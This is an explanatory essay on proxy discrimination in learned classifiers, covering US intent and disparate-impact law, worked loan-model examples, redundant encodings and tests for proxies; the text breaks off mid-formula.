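# Proxy discrimination in learned classifiers and the fairness measures that replace a test of intent

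## What an intent test asks, and why a trained classifier does not fit it

Proxy discrimination occurs when decisions based on a characteristic such as zip code or school put a group at a disadvantage because that characteristic helps predict who belongs to the group. The idea is older than computing, but it has become more important as lenders, employers, landlords and public agencies use classifiers to make decisions. A classifier is a model, fitted to past cases, that assigns people to categories such as "approve" or "reject". It can reject one group far more often than another even if it never receives anyone's race or sex.

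US law offers two ways to challenge such a result. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, which is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, whose use in decisions the law restricts. If a rule does not mention the attribute, the claimant usually has to meet an intent test by showing that someone made the decision because of the attribute. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice has unjustified unequal effects, whatever anyone intended. European law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, but direct discrimination there does not require a motive.

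### How a classifier reaches a decision

Suppose a bank wants to automate its decisions on small loans. Its staff first choose a target (the outcome the model will predict), such as whether a borrower repays within three years. They then choose the features (the facts about each applicant that the model will use), such as income, existing debt and years at the current address. The training data are the bank's old loans, with the feature values for each loan and whether the borrower repaid.

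Logistic regression, a simple and common kind of model, gives each feature a weight and turns the weighted sum into a score between 0 and 1:

s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ))

Here x₁ to xₙ are the applicant's features, w₁ to wₙ are the weights and b is a constant. Nobody at the bank sets the weights. A fitting procedure adjusts them until the scores match the old outcomes as closely as possible, which means making this sum over all past loans as small as possible:

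−Σ [y log s(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − s(x))]

The label y is 1 if the borrower repaid the loan and 0 if they defaulted. A confident score adds a lot to the sum if it is wrong and almost nothing if it is right. Finally, the bank picks a threshold for approval. If the threshold is 0.8, an applicant who scores 0.83 gets the loan and one who scores 0.78 does not.

Larger models replace the weighted sum with thousands of branching rules or the layers of a neural network, but the parts are the same. Swisher, in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, describes hiring tools that score applicants on education, commuting distance, choice of words and gaps in employment, and almost never sort anyone as Black or white. Most of the legal trouble arises because people choose the target, features, data and threshold, but the weights come from the fitting.

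### Effects and purposes in three Supreme Court cases

The American rule about effects comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971), a US Supreme Court case about a power station in North Carolina. Until 1965 the company openly confined Black workers to its Labor Department, where the highest-paid job paid less than the lowest-paid job in the four departments reserved for whites. When it ended that policy, it began to require a high school diploma for transfers out of Labor. On July 2, 1965, the day Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (the federal ban on employment discrimination) took effect, it added two aptitude tests for new employees seeking jobs in any department except Labor. The pass marks were close to the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

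Despite the suspicious date, the lower courts found no proof of a discriminatory purpose, and the company was paying two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school. The Supreme Court left that finding in place but still ruled for the workers. Chief Justice Burger wrote that good intent does not redeem tests that operate as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and do not measure ability to do the job. The company had never studied whether its requirements predicted performance, and white employees without diplomas who were hired before the rule were still doing the work well and earning promotions. Burger attributed the racial gap to segregated schools. Because the state had given Black children an inferior education, having a diploma was correlated with race, whether or not anyone at the company intended to use it that way.

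A claimant against a government body can invoke the constitutional guarantee of equal protection as well as the Title VII statute, but the constitutional claim requires proof of a discriminatory purpose. The Supreme Court held this in *Washington v. Davis* (1976), which concerned Test 21, an examination of vocabulary, reading and comprehension on which recruits to the District of Columbia police had to score 40 out of 80. Black applicants failed at four times the white rate. The appeals court applied the *Griggs* standard and held that this was enough, absent proof that the test measured performance on the job. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that an official act does not breach the Constitution solely because it affects racial groups unequally. It added that judges may often infer a discriminatory purpose from "the totality of the relevant facts", including the unequal effect. In this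 case other facts suggested there was no such purpose. Black recruits had made up 44% of the intake since August 1969, and the department had actively recruited them.

Three years later, in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court made clear how strong a purpose the claimant must prove. Massachusetts ranked every veteran who passed a civil service examination above every ordinary applicant, regardless of score. Helen Feeney, a state employee who was not a veteran, took several of these examinations. In 1971 she had the second-highest score for a post with the Board of Dental Examiners but ranked sixth, behind five male veterans. In 1973 she had the third-highest score for another post but ranked behind 12 male veterans, 11 of whom had scored lower.

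Over 98% of the state's veterans were men, partly because federal rules had limited women's enlistment and largely because no draft had ever included women. Being a veteran therefore almost guaranteed that a person was male, although many non-veterans were men too. Justice Stevens, concurring, counted 1,867,000 men and 2,954,000 women among the people the preference disadvantaged, so about 39% of them were men. For Stevens, this largely settled the matter, because too many men lost out for the law to be a device for favouring men.

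The Supreme Court majority accepted that the legislators must have known whom they were helping, but held that a discriminatory purpose is "more than intent as volition or intent as awareness of consequences". The decision-maker must have chosen the course at least in part "because of", and not merely "in spite of", the harm to the group. An inevitable effect can support a strong inference that someone wanted it, but the majority called this inference "a working tool, not a synonym for proof", and found that the statute's history contradicted it.

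Justice Marshall argued in dissent that wanting to help one group does not rule out wanting to hold back another, and that when the effect is so lopsided and foreseeable, the state should have to prove that sex played no part. Marshall also pointed to milder ways of helping veterans. About 41 states and the federal government added points to a veteran's score, usually five, or ten for a disabled veteran. The majority's view remains the constitutional rule, and under it Feeney lost even though milder schemes existed.

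### The three steps of a disparate impact claim

A gentler scheme does matter under Title VII. Congress wrote the disparate impact claim into the statute in 1991, after a Supreme Court decision had weakened it, as Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, recount. The claim has three steps:

1. The claimant shows that a practice causes a disparity between groups.
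2. The employer must then justify the practice as "job-related and consistent with business necessity", in the wording that *The Roots of Disparate Impact* gives.
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative. The legal text *Disparate Impact* describes this as another selection device that would serve the employer's legitimate interest without a similar effect.

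For the first step, federal guidelines on employee selection use the four-fifths rule as a benchmark. A group's selection ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. A ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of disparate impact.

Two sets of figures in the *Griggs* opinion give ratios far below 0.8, though neither describes the company's own applicants. In a case that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission decided in 1966, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a battery that included the same two tests, a ratio of 6/58, or 0.10. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men in North Carolina had finished high school, so a diploma rule applied to that population would give a ratio of 12/34, or 0.35.

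The four-fifths rule compares success rates, so a ratio of failure rates can mislead. Black applicants in *Davis* failed four times as often as white applicants. On a test with failure rates of 5% and 20%, the selection ratio would be 80/95, or 0.84, and the test would pass. With failure rates of 20% and 80%, the selection ratio would be 20/80, or 0.25, and the test would fail. The rule may also lose its official standing. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on inadvertent discrimination in hiring, which appear to be the ones that contain the rule.

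Classifiers also complicate this claim. Swisher asks which practice a claimant should challenge when a model uses a hundred features and the disparity comes from their interaction. If the claimant singles out zip code, the defendant will reply that it predicts something legitimate, such as commuting time. Still, resolving these problems requires identifying a cause and weighing a justification, not finding a motive.

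### Whose intent could a claimant prove?

Removing race from a classifier's features changes the legal position of a public agency that uses it. An explicit racial classification is presumptively invalid "regardless of purported motivation", as the Supreme Court repeated in *Feeney*, so a claimant challenging a model that takes race as an input does not have to prove motive. Without that input, the model is a neutral rule, even if the remaining features allow the same sorting. Banks and colleagues expect that courts would not treat such a reconstruction of race as a racial classification, because the Supreme Court defines the term formally. The claimant would then have to prove that someone acted with a discriminatory purpose.

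The developer's intent is the obvious one to examine, since the developer chose the target, the features and the data. Proof would have to come from messages, design documents or testimony showing that someone added a feature, or kept a model, at least partly because it would screen out the group. Test results that reveal a disparity prove only that the developer knew about it, which is not enough after *Feeney*. A developer who never ran the test is at even less legal risk, which creates a perverse incentive not to test. Proving intent is difficult in practice. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday after more than a hundred rejections through its screening platform. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* reports that the judge dismissed the disparate treatment claim for lack of signs of intent but let the disparate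 impact claims proceed.

A deployer, the bank or employer that uses the model, may have bought it from someone else and not know its weights. It chooses only which product to buy, where to set the threshold, and whether to follow the score. A claimant would need evidence that the deployer made one of these choices in order to accept fewer members of the group. The claimant could look, for example, for a change to the threshold just after managers saw results by race.

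Sometimes the only people who acted from prejudice are those whose past decisions became the training data. According to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, Amazon trained a recruiting tool on ten years of résumés from a mostly male workforce, and the tool favoured men's résumés and penalised women's. To show intent here, a claimant would have to reconstruct the motives of many managers over a decade and then attribute them to whoever uses the model today. *Feeney* is an obstacle to that attribution. Massachusetts's hiring reproduced the effects of the armed forces' enlistment rules, but the Supreme Court refused to attribute the purpose of those rules to the state. Justice Stewart wrote that the "history of discrimination against women in the military is not on trial". For claims under Title VII, by contrast, the Supreme Court held in *Griggs* that even well-meant practices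 may not "freeze" the results of earlier discrimination.

As for the model itself, Swisher calls the doctrines of *Davis* and *Feeney* "essentially useless" for algorithms, because the decision-maker is a process of statistical optimisation and has no intent. The loan example supports the narrower claim that the model has no intent. The fitting procedure minimises a sum that contains only scores and repayments, so if zip code ends up with a large weight, it is because that weight reduced the errors. The closest equivalent to a "because of" would be an extra term in the sum that rewarded excluding a group, but somebody would have had to write that term, which returns the question to the developer's intent. Some theorists nevertheless ascribe intent to software.

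An intent test still seems to have some use for classifiers. A legislature has no single mind either, and the majority in *Feeney* looked for its purpose in the law's text, history and effects. People who build and buy classifiers also leave records that a court could examine. Banks and colleagues call the intent standard "unworkable, if not incoherent" for AI, partly because complex systems are hard to explain in a way that would support an inference from their effects to what a human intended. A judge can ordinarily reason that an official who foresaw an inevitable result may have wanted it. There is little basis for that inference if nobody foresaw the result and nobody can say afterwards which features produced it.

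### Masking

An intent test does cover masking, the term writers on algorithmic discrimination use for deliberately using a proxy to hide a motive. For example, a lender who wants fewer Black borrowers but cannot say so might add census tract to a model's features because it will help screen them out. This is disparate treatment, with or without the software. Courts treat a neutral rule that is "an obvious pretext" for racial discrimination like an open racial classification, and the Supreme Court noted in *Feeney* that an effect with no plausible neutral explanation would itself show that the rule was not neutral.

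Banks and colleagues describe a lender whose model, by contrast, was not meant to use race. It is fitted to predict default and gives weight to where applicants shop, which banks they use and which census tracts they live in. These features predict default partly because of what they reveal about race, through segregated housing, unequal inheritance and unequal access to ordinary credit. Yet this model and the masked one could have the same features and weights and reject the same people. They differ in why somebody chose census tract as a feature, and the finished model does not record that reason.

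The lender who masks also has a neutral explanation, that tract predicts default. Since a proxy is seldom perfect, some white applicants will also lose out, much as nonveteran men did in Massachusetts. So courts applying an intent test may often miss masking, even though the test prohibits it. A disparate impact claim follows the same three steps for both lenders, so a court doesn't first have to tell them apart. Such a claim can also reveal a hidden motive, as the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights points out, because a claimant who alleges unequal effects gains access to the defendant's internal records and may find evidence there for a claim of intentional discrimination.

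## How a classifier that never sees race or sex can still sort by it

A lender can end up with a model that relies on census tracts even if nobody meant to conceal discrimination. Training gives weight to any feature that reduces prediction errors, whatever the reason. If one group repays loans more often than another, group membership predicts repayment, and so does any feature that helps reveal it.

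Computer scientists call leaving the protected attribute out of the data "fairness through unawareness" or "blindness". Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, notes that few researchers favour it, because a model can effectively recreate the missing attribute from the others. The idea has appealed more to regulators. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development once proposed to shield housing algorithms from disparate impact liability if they used neither protected attributes nor close proxies, though the final rule dropped the language on algorithms (Xiang, 2022).

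### Two worlds with the same model

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank for loans, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. In group A, 80% live in the north of the city and 20% in the south. The reverse is true of group B. The bank's model receives only each applicant's neighbourhood, and the bank approves anyone whose expected repayment rate exceeds 80%. The past borrowers in the training data resembled these applicants.

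In World 1, members of A repay at 90% and members of B at 70%, wherever they live. In World 2, northerners repay at 86% and southerners at 74%, whichever group they belong to. These are the numbers who would repay:

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1, north | 360 of 400 | 70 of 100 | 430 of 500 (86%) |
| World 1, south | 90 of 100 | 280 of 400 | 370 of 500 (74%) |
| World 2, north | 344 of 400 | 86 of 100 | 430 of 500 (86%) |
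| World 2, south | 74 of 100 | 296 of 400 | 370 of 500 (74%) |

The training data do not record group, so only the last column affects the model, and that column is the same in both worlds. With a single yes-or-no feature, the training sum is smallest when each neighbourhood's score equals its past repayment rate. The model therefore gives northerners a score of 0.86 and southerners 0.74. (In the logistic formula, b is 1.05 and the weight on living in the north is 0.77.) The bank approves the north and rejects the south, so it approves 80% of A and 20% of B, for a selection ratio of 20/80, or 0.25.

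The causes are different, though. In World 1, repayment differs between the groups wherever people live. Members of B might earn less than members of A because employers discriminate against them, for example, and moving north would not help. Neighbourhood is useful to the bank only because it is a clue to group. In World 2, where people live affects whether they repay. Perhaps a large factory in the south has closed, and everyone who lives there has had trouble repaying. More members of B lose out because more of them live there. This may also be unjust, since past housing discrimination could explain why they live there.

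The bank can't tell the worlds apart from the original model and its approval rates, but it could if it recorded group and refitted the model with both features. In World 1, the weight on living in the north would fall to zero and membership of A would get a weight of 1.35. In World 2, living in the north would keep its weight of 0.77 and group would get zero. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) use the term proxy discrimination only for cases in which a practice is useful at least partly because of its disparate impact. Their definition covers World 1 but not World 2, although other writers define a proxy differently.

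The bank might respond by deleting neighbourhood as well. With no features left, the model would predict a repayment rate of exactly 80% for everyone and nobody would get a loan, so the bank has a strong reason to look for another feature. Suppose it knows who has a savings account, that 70% of A and 30% of B have one, and that within each group having an account is unrelated to neighbourhood or repayment. In World 1, account holders repay at 84% and others at 76%. The bank now approves only account holders, so it accepts 70% of A and 30% of B. In World 2 the figures are 81.4% and 78.6%, and the bank makes the same decisions. Deleting neighbourhood backfires in World 2 because it replaces a feature that reflected a real local difference with one that predicts repayment only because it indicates group membership.

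Deleting strong proxies is a popular approach, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) suggests that policymakers may come to expect it. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection* (2023) tested it on Adult, a standard dataset of US census records, by removing the sensitive attributes and then the features highly correlated with them. The remaining features still predicted the sensitive attributes, and some discrimination persisted, which the paper attributes to non-linear proxies. Every classifier also performed worse after the deletions.

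### How weak signals combine

In the loan example, neighbourhood is a strong clue, since guessing A for every northerner and B for every southerner would be right 80% of the time. Many real features are much weaker. *Classification*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, gives the example of visiting pinterest.com, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One visit reveals very little, but a browsing history contains many such clues.

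Suppose a lender has 100 yes-or-no features that are independent within each group, and the answer to each is "yes" for 55% of group A and 45% of group B. The groups are the same size, so the odds that an applicant belongs to A start at 1 to 1. By Bayes' rule, each "yes" multiplies those odds by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and each "no" divides them by the same number. A typical member of A has 55 yeses and 45 noes. The ten extra yeses raise the odds to (0.55/0.45)¹⁰, or about 7.4 to 1, which is a probability of 88%.

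Not everyone is typical, so the accuracy over the whole population is a little lower. The simplest rule is to guess A if more than half the answers are "yes". With one feature this is right 55% of the time, with 25 features about 69%, with 101 about 84% and with 401 about 98%. (Odd numbers avoid ties.)

In World 1, a model trained to predict repayment would in effect guess each applicant's group, even without being instructed to. Suppose the features are related to repayment only through group membership. An applicant's expected repayment rate is then 70% plus 20 percentage points times the probability of belonging to A, which exceeds 80% exactly when the applicant is more likely to belong to A than to B. With 401 features, an accurate model would approve about 98% of A and 2% of B, while a model given group directly would approve all of A and none of B. The textbook chapter calls this a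 redundant encoding, meaning that after the attribute is removed, training recovers it from the other features and produces an essentially equivalent classifier.

Sometimes information about race or sex is spread through the data, so deleting a few features does not remove it. The chapter describes a hypothetical start-up that predicts income from a person's genome. DNA carries information about ancestry, and ancestry correlates with income in countries such as the United States, so the prediction would be better than chance. Removing a few genetic markers would not prevent this. *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?* (Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which models distinguished Black from white patients using their clinical notes. The models scored as high as 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while more than 40 physicians could not identify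 patients' race from the same notes.

Cheng and colleagues found less improvement in real data than the calculation suggests. Using the health records of about 5.2 million American patients who had reported their race or ethnicity, they first predicted race or ethnicity from names and addresses, then added over 1,000 other features, including insurance plans, allergies, diagnoses and medical procedures. The added features helped very little, and the predictions remained noisy. This is likely because real features overlap, whereas the calculation assumes that each one adds new information. If a hundred features all reflect where someone lives, for example, all but the first few add almost nothing.

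The finding counts against the common assumption that a model with enough data will recover race almost perfectly. It does not show that race is hard to infer from ordinary records, because the baseline already included names and addresses, which are informative. A classifier without the protected attribute will often rely on a partial reconstruction of it, as the neighbourhood model does.

### Other routes to unequal outcomes

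Proxies are only one way a classifier can come to disadvantage a group. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), by the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the technology researcher Solon Barocas, sets out several, and much of the later literature follows it. They had summarised the article a year earlier for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), which goes through the stages of building a model and describes what can go wrong at each.

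The choice of target can disadvantage a protected group. An employer who wants to predict which applicants will be "good" employees must choose a measure of that, such as sales or length of service. Reasonable people will disagree about which to use, and each choice may affect protected groups differently. A target can also be a poor stand-in for what the user cares about, as when a health programme predicts patients' costs instead of their needs. Deleting race from the features doesn't fix this, because the model still predicts the same target.

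The labels (the recorded outcomes for past cases) can be biased even if the target is sensible. Barocas and Selbst give the example of an employer who has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges. A model trained on those decisions may learn to do the same. In criminal justice the target might be reoffending, but the data record only arrests or convictions. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that Black and white people who commit the same minor drug offence are often arrested at different rates, so a model that predicts arrests can overstate the risk that Black defendants pose. Deleting race from the data would leave that label unchanged. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting arrests for violent offences instead, which researchers believe to be less distorted.

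*Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) describes an early example of biased labels. In the 1980s, an employee of a British medical school wrote a program to imitate the school's human selectors. To match their past decisions, the employee gave negative weights to applicants who were female or "non-Caucasian". The Commission for Racial Equality found that the school had discriminated illegally, and that the program had replicated what the selectors were already doing. Today a developer could fit a model to the same decisions without recording sex or ethnicity. An investigator would find no weight labelled "female", but the model could still imitate the selectors by using names, schools or hobbies.

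Unrepresentative samples cause a different problem. If an employer has hired few older workers, its records contain few examples of older workers doing well. Barocas and Selbst note that those who did well may have had different credentials from their younger colleagues. A model fitted mostly to younger workers will then undervalue older workers' strengths. The remedy is more records of older workers, or a model that can weight features differently by age. Deleting age from the data adds no records and rules out the second option.

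Features can also be too coarse. Employers often give great weight to the reputation of an applicant's university, which may reveal little about the applicant's skills. If members of a group attend prestigious universities less often, employers will overlook more of that group's capable members. More detailed information might identify them, but unlike reputation, it costs money to collect.

Corbett-Davies and Goel show how a bank could deliberately make its risk estimates coarse by basing them on neighbourhood alone and ignoring income and credit history. If both groups default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, as they do in World 2, the estimates will be correct on average for each group. But the bank will turn away creditworthy people who live in high-risk neighbourhoods. In World 2 they include 296 members of B, some of whom the bank could probably have identified as creditworthy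 from their incomes. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that an inexperienced designer can produce the same effect unintentionally by leaving out important predictors.

Proxies, the last route, can cause a disparity even if the target is right and the data are accurate and detailed. The software company Evolv found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors of how soon an employee would quit. It excluded distance because residential segregation could make it a proxy for race, though other companies used it. Barocas and Selbst call models with proxy effects "too good" because they accurately reflect an unequal world, whereas faulty data produce models that are "not good enough". They see no obvious way to decide how strong a correlation with a protected group has to be before it is worrying, or how relevant a feature has to be to justify its use.

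### What removing the attribute changes

Removing a protected attribute can still reduce a disparity. In World 1, a model that used group would approve all of A and none of B, whereas the neighbourhood model approves 80% of A and 20% of B. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, found a similar effect in real data. They trained pairs of models, with and without a protected attribute, on two US census datasets and one dataset on unemployed people in Switzerland. Leaving the attribute out generally cut the gap in selection rates by 15% to 80%, while accuracy fell by less than 1% and sometimes rose. Leaving out race cut the gap by around 20%.

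The shape of the logistic curve is part of the explanation. Logistic regression gives group membership a single weight, which shifts every member's weighted sum by the same amount. A shift that raises a score from 0.90 to 0.95 would raise a score of 0.50 to 0.68, because the curve is steepest in the middle. If the threshold is 0.5, a modest average difference between groups can therefore change many decisions. Höltgen and Oliver show this with a model that predicts from education and sex whether New Yorkers earn at least $50,000. Men needed an associate's degree for a positive prediction, while women needed a master's. When sex was removed as an input, the model applied the same standard to both, and its accuracy fell only from 70.0% to 69.9%.

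In other cases, removing a protected attribute makes the errors worse for the group the removal is supposed to protect. Among people with similar criminal records, men usually pose a higher risk of future violence than women do. A risk score that ignores sex can therefore overstate women's risk and lead judges to treat them too harshly. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that Wisconsin and some other jurisdictions use sex-specific tools for this reason.

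Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied a feature whose predictive value depended on race. They predicted colorectal cancer over ten years among 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. A recorded family history was associated with 74% higher odds of cancer for white participants but made no detectable difference for Black participants. Black participants had higher cancer rates, yet they were less likely to report a family history and more likely to say they did not know. The lack of a recorded history was therefore weaker evidence of low risk for Black participants than for white participants.

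A model without race had to give family history the same weight for everyone, and it underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for white ones. When Zink and colleagues added race and let the weight on family history vary with it, Black participants went from 66.1% to 74.4% of the half with the highest predicted risk. The model's overall ranking of people by risk barely improved, from 0.606 to 0.613 on a scale from 0.5 to 1. But doctors who used the race-blind model to decide whom to screen would screen fewer Black patients.

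Removing the attribute from the bank's records, and not just from the model's features, also makes a disparity harder to discover. Without a record of group, the bank could fill in only the last column of the table above, so it could not calculate the selection ratio or find out which world it was in. Many real lenders are in this position because they do not collect data on race or because federal rules forbid it, as Cheng and colleagues note. Auditors often estimate race from surnames and addresses instead, which works only because those features are redundant encodings of race. When race is easier to infer from a lender's data, an auditor can measure a disparity more accurately, but a model can also more easily sort people by race without receiving it.

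## What makes a feature a proxy, and how to test for one

Almost every feature in a large dataset has some correlation with race or sex, so correlation alone can't make a feature a proxy. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle haemoglobin allele. The result correlates with race, but a doctor who uses it to predict sickle cell anaemia is testing for the cause of the disease, so it would be odd to call the test a stand-in for race. The size of a correlation also depends on where it is measured. A feature could be unrelated to race worldwide, closely related to it in the United States, unrelated in Georgia and closely related in Atlanta. A definition of a proxy has to specify which connections between a feature and a group matter, and writers disagree about that.

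### Three definitions and two cases

Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, sorts the definitions into statistical, historical and intentional ones, and tries them on the same hypothetical cases. In "Facebook Group", the law forbids life insurers to use genetic information. An insurer's model never receives a genetic test result, but it does use membership of a Facebook support group for people with a particular genetic disease. In "Unintentional Redlining", a bank's model has no data on race and uses zip code to predict repayment. Black and Latino applicants are refused loans disproportionately often. (Redlining was the practice of denying services to neighbourhoods because of the race of the people who lived there.)

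Under Prince and Schwarcz's statistical definition, whether a feature is a proxy depends on why it is useful. Membership of the support group predicts insurance claims because members tend to have the mutation. An insurer that already knew who had the mutation would probably learn nothing from the membership list, so membership is a proxy. Zip code is different because it also reflects wealth and income, which help predict repayment among applicants of the same race. Hellman concludes that the definition misses redlining.

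That conclusion depends on how strictly one reads Prince and Schwarcz. Hellman takes them to mean that a proxy predicts the target only through the protected attribute, but the wording Tschantz quotes is "at least in part". Under that wording, zip code is a proxy if any of its predictive power comes through race. Both readings are hard to accept, because the strict one excludes a feature that owes 90% of its predictive power to race and the loose one includes a feature that owes 1%.

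Under the historical definition, a feature is a proxy when it picks out the people it does because of a causal chain that began with discrimination against the group. Zip code plausibly qualifies, since housing discrimination helped determine who lives where. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson holds this view in a 2025 account that Hellman discusses, and she does not require the feature to correlate with the group today. But the definition does not cover the Facebook group, because people with a genetic disease would want to meet others in the same position even in a society that had never discriminated against them.

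On the intentional definition, which Hellman finds in *Feeney*, a feature is a proxy only if someone chose it because it picks out the group. This covers the lender who adds census tract to keep out Black borrowers, but it covers neither of Hellman's cases and almost no features in machine learning. US law is also unsettled on whether such an intention is enough by itself. For example, a university might give a preference to applicants whose parents did not attend college in order to admit more Black and Latino students. In a July 2025 memorandum, Attorney General Pam Bondi treats neutral criteria that "function as proxies" as unlawful if an institution adopts them to advantage or disadvantage people by race. Hellman and some other scholars defend policies like the university's.

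### Why the definitions disagree

Hellman argues that no fact about proxies could settle which definition is right, because people use the word in all three ways. Johnson disagrees and defends the historical account as a description of what proxies are. But Johnson tests the account on cases that feel morally dubious, and Hellman replies that such intuitions are probably about whether the law should judge a decision based on the feature as if it were based on the protected attribute. Hellman thinks this is the question people care about. If the law should treat the decision that way, the decision is not necessarily wrong, but whoever made it needs a much stronger justification.

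Whether a classifier can use proxies depends on what counts as discrimination. Hellman describes an employer, Jack, who consciously rejects race as a criterion but unconsciously sees a Black applicant, Jamal, as less qualified, and hires a white applicant instead. Jack has not discriminated by race if discrimination means acting for a reason the decision-maker accepts, but he has if it means that race caused the worse treatment. A model has no reasons of its own, so on the "reasons" view a proxy exists only if a person deliberately put it there. On the "causes" view, all three definitions remain possible.

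Choosing among them requires explaining why the law protects some attributes and not others. Hellman's own answer, which the paper does not defend, is that treating people differently by race or sex is more likely to demean them than treating them differently by the first letter of their surname. On this view, a feature is a proxy if using it conveys a message similar to that of using the protected attribute. Rejecting graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, conveys much the same message as rejecting women. Zip code is a closer case, and if it qualifies, it is because people know the history of redlining. The preference for first-generation students does not qualify, even if the university adopted it for racial reasons.

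This account has an awkward consequence for large models, because a combination of 401 weak signals can identify a person's group far more accurately than a zip code, but nobody can read a message in it. Larry Alexander and Kevin Cole, whose 1997 article Tschantz summarises, accept something like this consequence. They think that hidden proxies do not reinforce hostile attitudes, and they hesitate to condemn them while they stay hidden. Prince and Schwarcz think that laws against using predictive traits exist to prevent certain outcomes, such as people with a mutation paying more for insurance, and a hidden proxy produces the same outcome as open use. So the features that trouble Prince and Schwarcz most may not trouble Alexander and Cole at all, even if they agree on every fact about the model.

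Tschantz, who compared the definitions in computer science and law, also declined to pick one. He found that "proxy discrimination" refers to several related concerns: that a feature can reveal the group, that the model uses the feature, that the model uses it because it reveals the group, and that decisions end up unequal as a result. No subset of these is clearly necessary and sufficient. Tschantz warns that a precise definition will either be artificially narrow or forbid almost all classification. The available tests mostly measure one or two of these concerns each, so they can give conflicting results for the same model. None of them can establish the history or intention behind a feature, which require evidence from outside the data.

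### The coefficient-shift test

The test closest to Prince and Schwarcz's definition compares two regressions. An auditor first regresses an outcome Y on the suspected feature W and a set of legitimate factors X, then adds the protected attribute A:

Y = μ + φW + γX + ε

Y = μ′ + φ′W + κA + γ′X + ε′

The shift is φ − φ′. If W was a proxy for A, its coefficient shrinks when A is added to the regression. In ordinary least squares, the shift equals κ × δ, where δ is the coefficient on W in a regression of A on W and X. A shift therefore occurs only if the feature helps to predict the group and the group still helps to predict the outcome once the feature is known.

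The earlier refit of the loan model with group added was a test of this kind. In World 1, where neighbourhood was only a clue to group, κ is 0.20 and δ is 0.60, so the shift is 0.12, the whole of the original coefficient. In World 2, κ is zero, so there is no shift.

Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, apply the test to insurance prices. They flag a feature if the shift is statistically significant and exceeds 10% of the original coefficient, a threshold they describe as a judgement. They also found a mistake in the usual calculation of significance. The variance of the shift is

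Var(φ − φ′) = Var(φ) + Var(φ′) − 2 Cov(φ, φ′)

Auditors commonly leave out the last term, which makes the shift look less certain than it is. The term is needed because both regressions use the same prices, so their estimates tend to rise and fall together. Huang and Hooker tried both formulas on the premiums that 34 Illinois car insurers quoted across 923 zip codes for one driver profile, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with a 2016 Toyota Camry. They flagged no insurers with the usual formula. With the corrected one, the shift was significant for all 34 and large enough to flag for 16. The protected attribute was whether a zip code's population was at least 50% non-white, not the race of any customer. Huang and Hooker present the result as an illustration, not a verdict on the insurers.

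To apply Prince and Schwarcz's definition, however, an auditor needs records of the target, such as who repaid or who made a claim, rather than only prices or decisions. Suppose an auditor of the neighbourhood model regresses the bank's decisions, instead of repayment, on neighbourhood and group. Neighbourhood explains every decision perfectly, so adding group changes nothing, even in World 1. When prices are the outcome, a shift can appear only if the auditor's regression omits part of the pricing formula or gets its shape wrong.

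The test's result can also depend on the type of regression. Tschantz considers two features that predict the target equally well. Ridge regression, a variant that tends to spread weight across correlated features, gives each a coefficient of 1 when it is used alone and 0.5 when both are included. The test would then imply that each is a proxy for the other.

### Measuring what a feature reveals

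Other tests measure how well a feature reveals the group, without considering the target. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, call this proxy capacity, a term they take from Tschantz. They argue that a claim of direct discrimination in Europe based on a proxy needs both proxy capacity and proxy use, which is the feature's influence on the model's output. For example, a face recognition system's images may reveal skin colour without the system using it to anyone's disadvantage.

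A common measure of capacity is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero if the two are independent. Weerts and colleagues calculated it for the Adult census dataset. The feature most informative about sex was a person's relationship to the householder, which scored only 0.271 on a scale they describe as running from 0 to 1. Yet 19,715 of the 19,716 people recorded as "husband" were male, and 2,328 of the 2,331 recorded as "wife" were female. The score is low because it averages over all categories, and others, such as "own child", contain many people of both sexes.

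Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes looking at a feature's most revealing value or range of values instead of its average. Sharma works for Upstart, an AI lending marketplace that funded the research and has patents pending on the methods. The test flags a feature if, in some region R of its values, the share of people who belong to the group reaches a threshold T:

max over R of P(group | R) ≥ T, where T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

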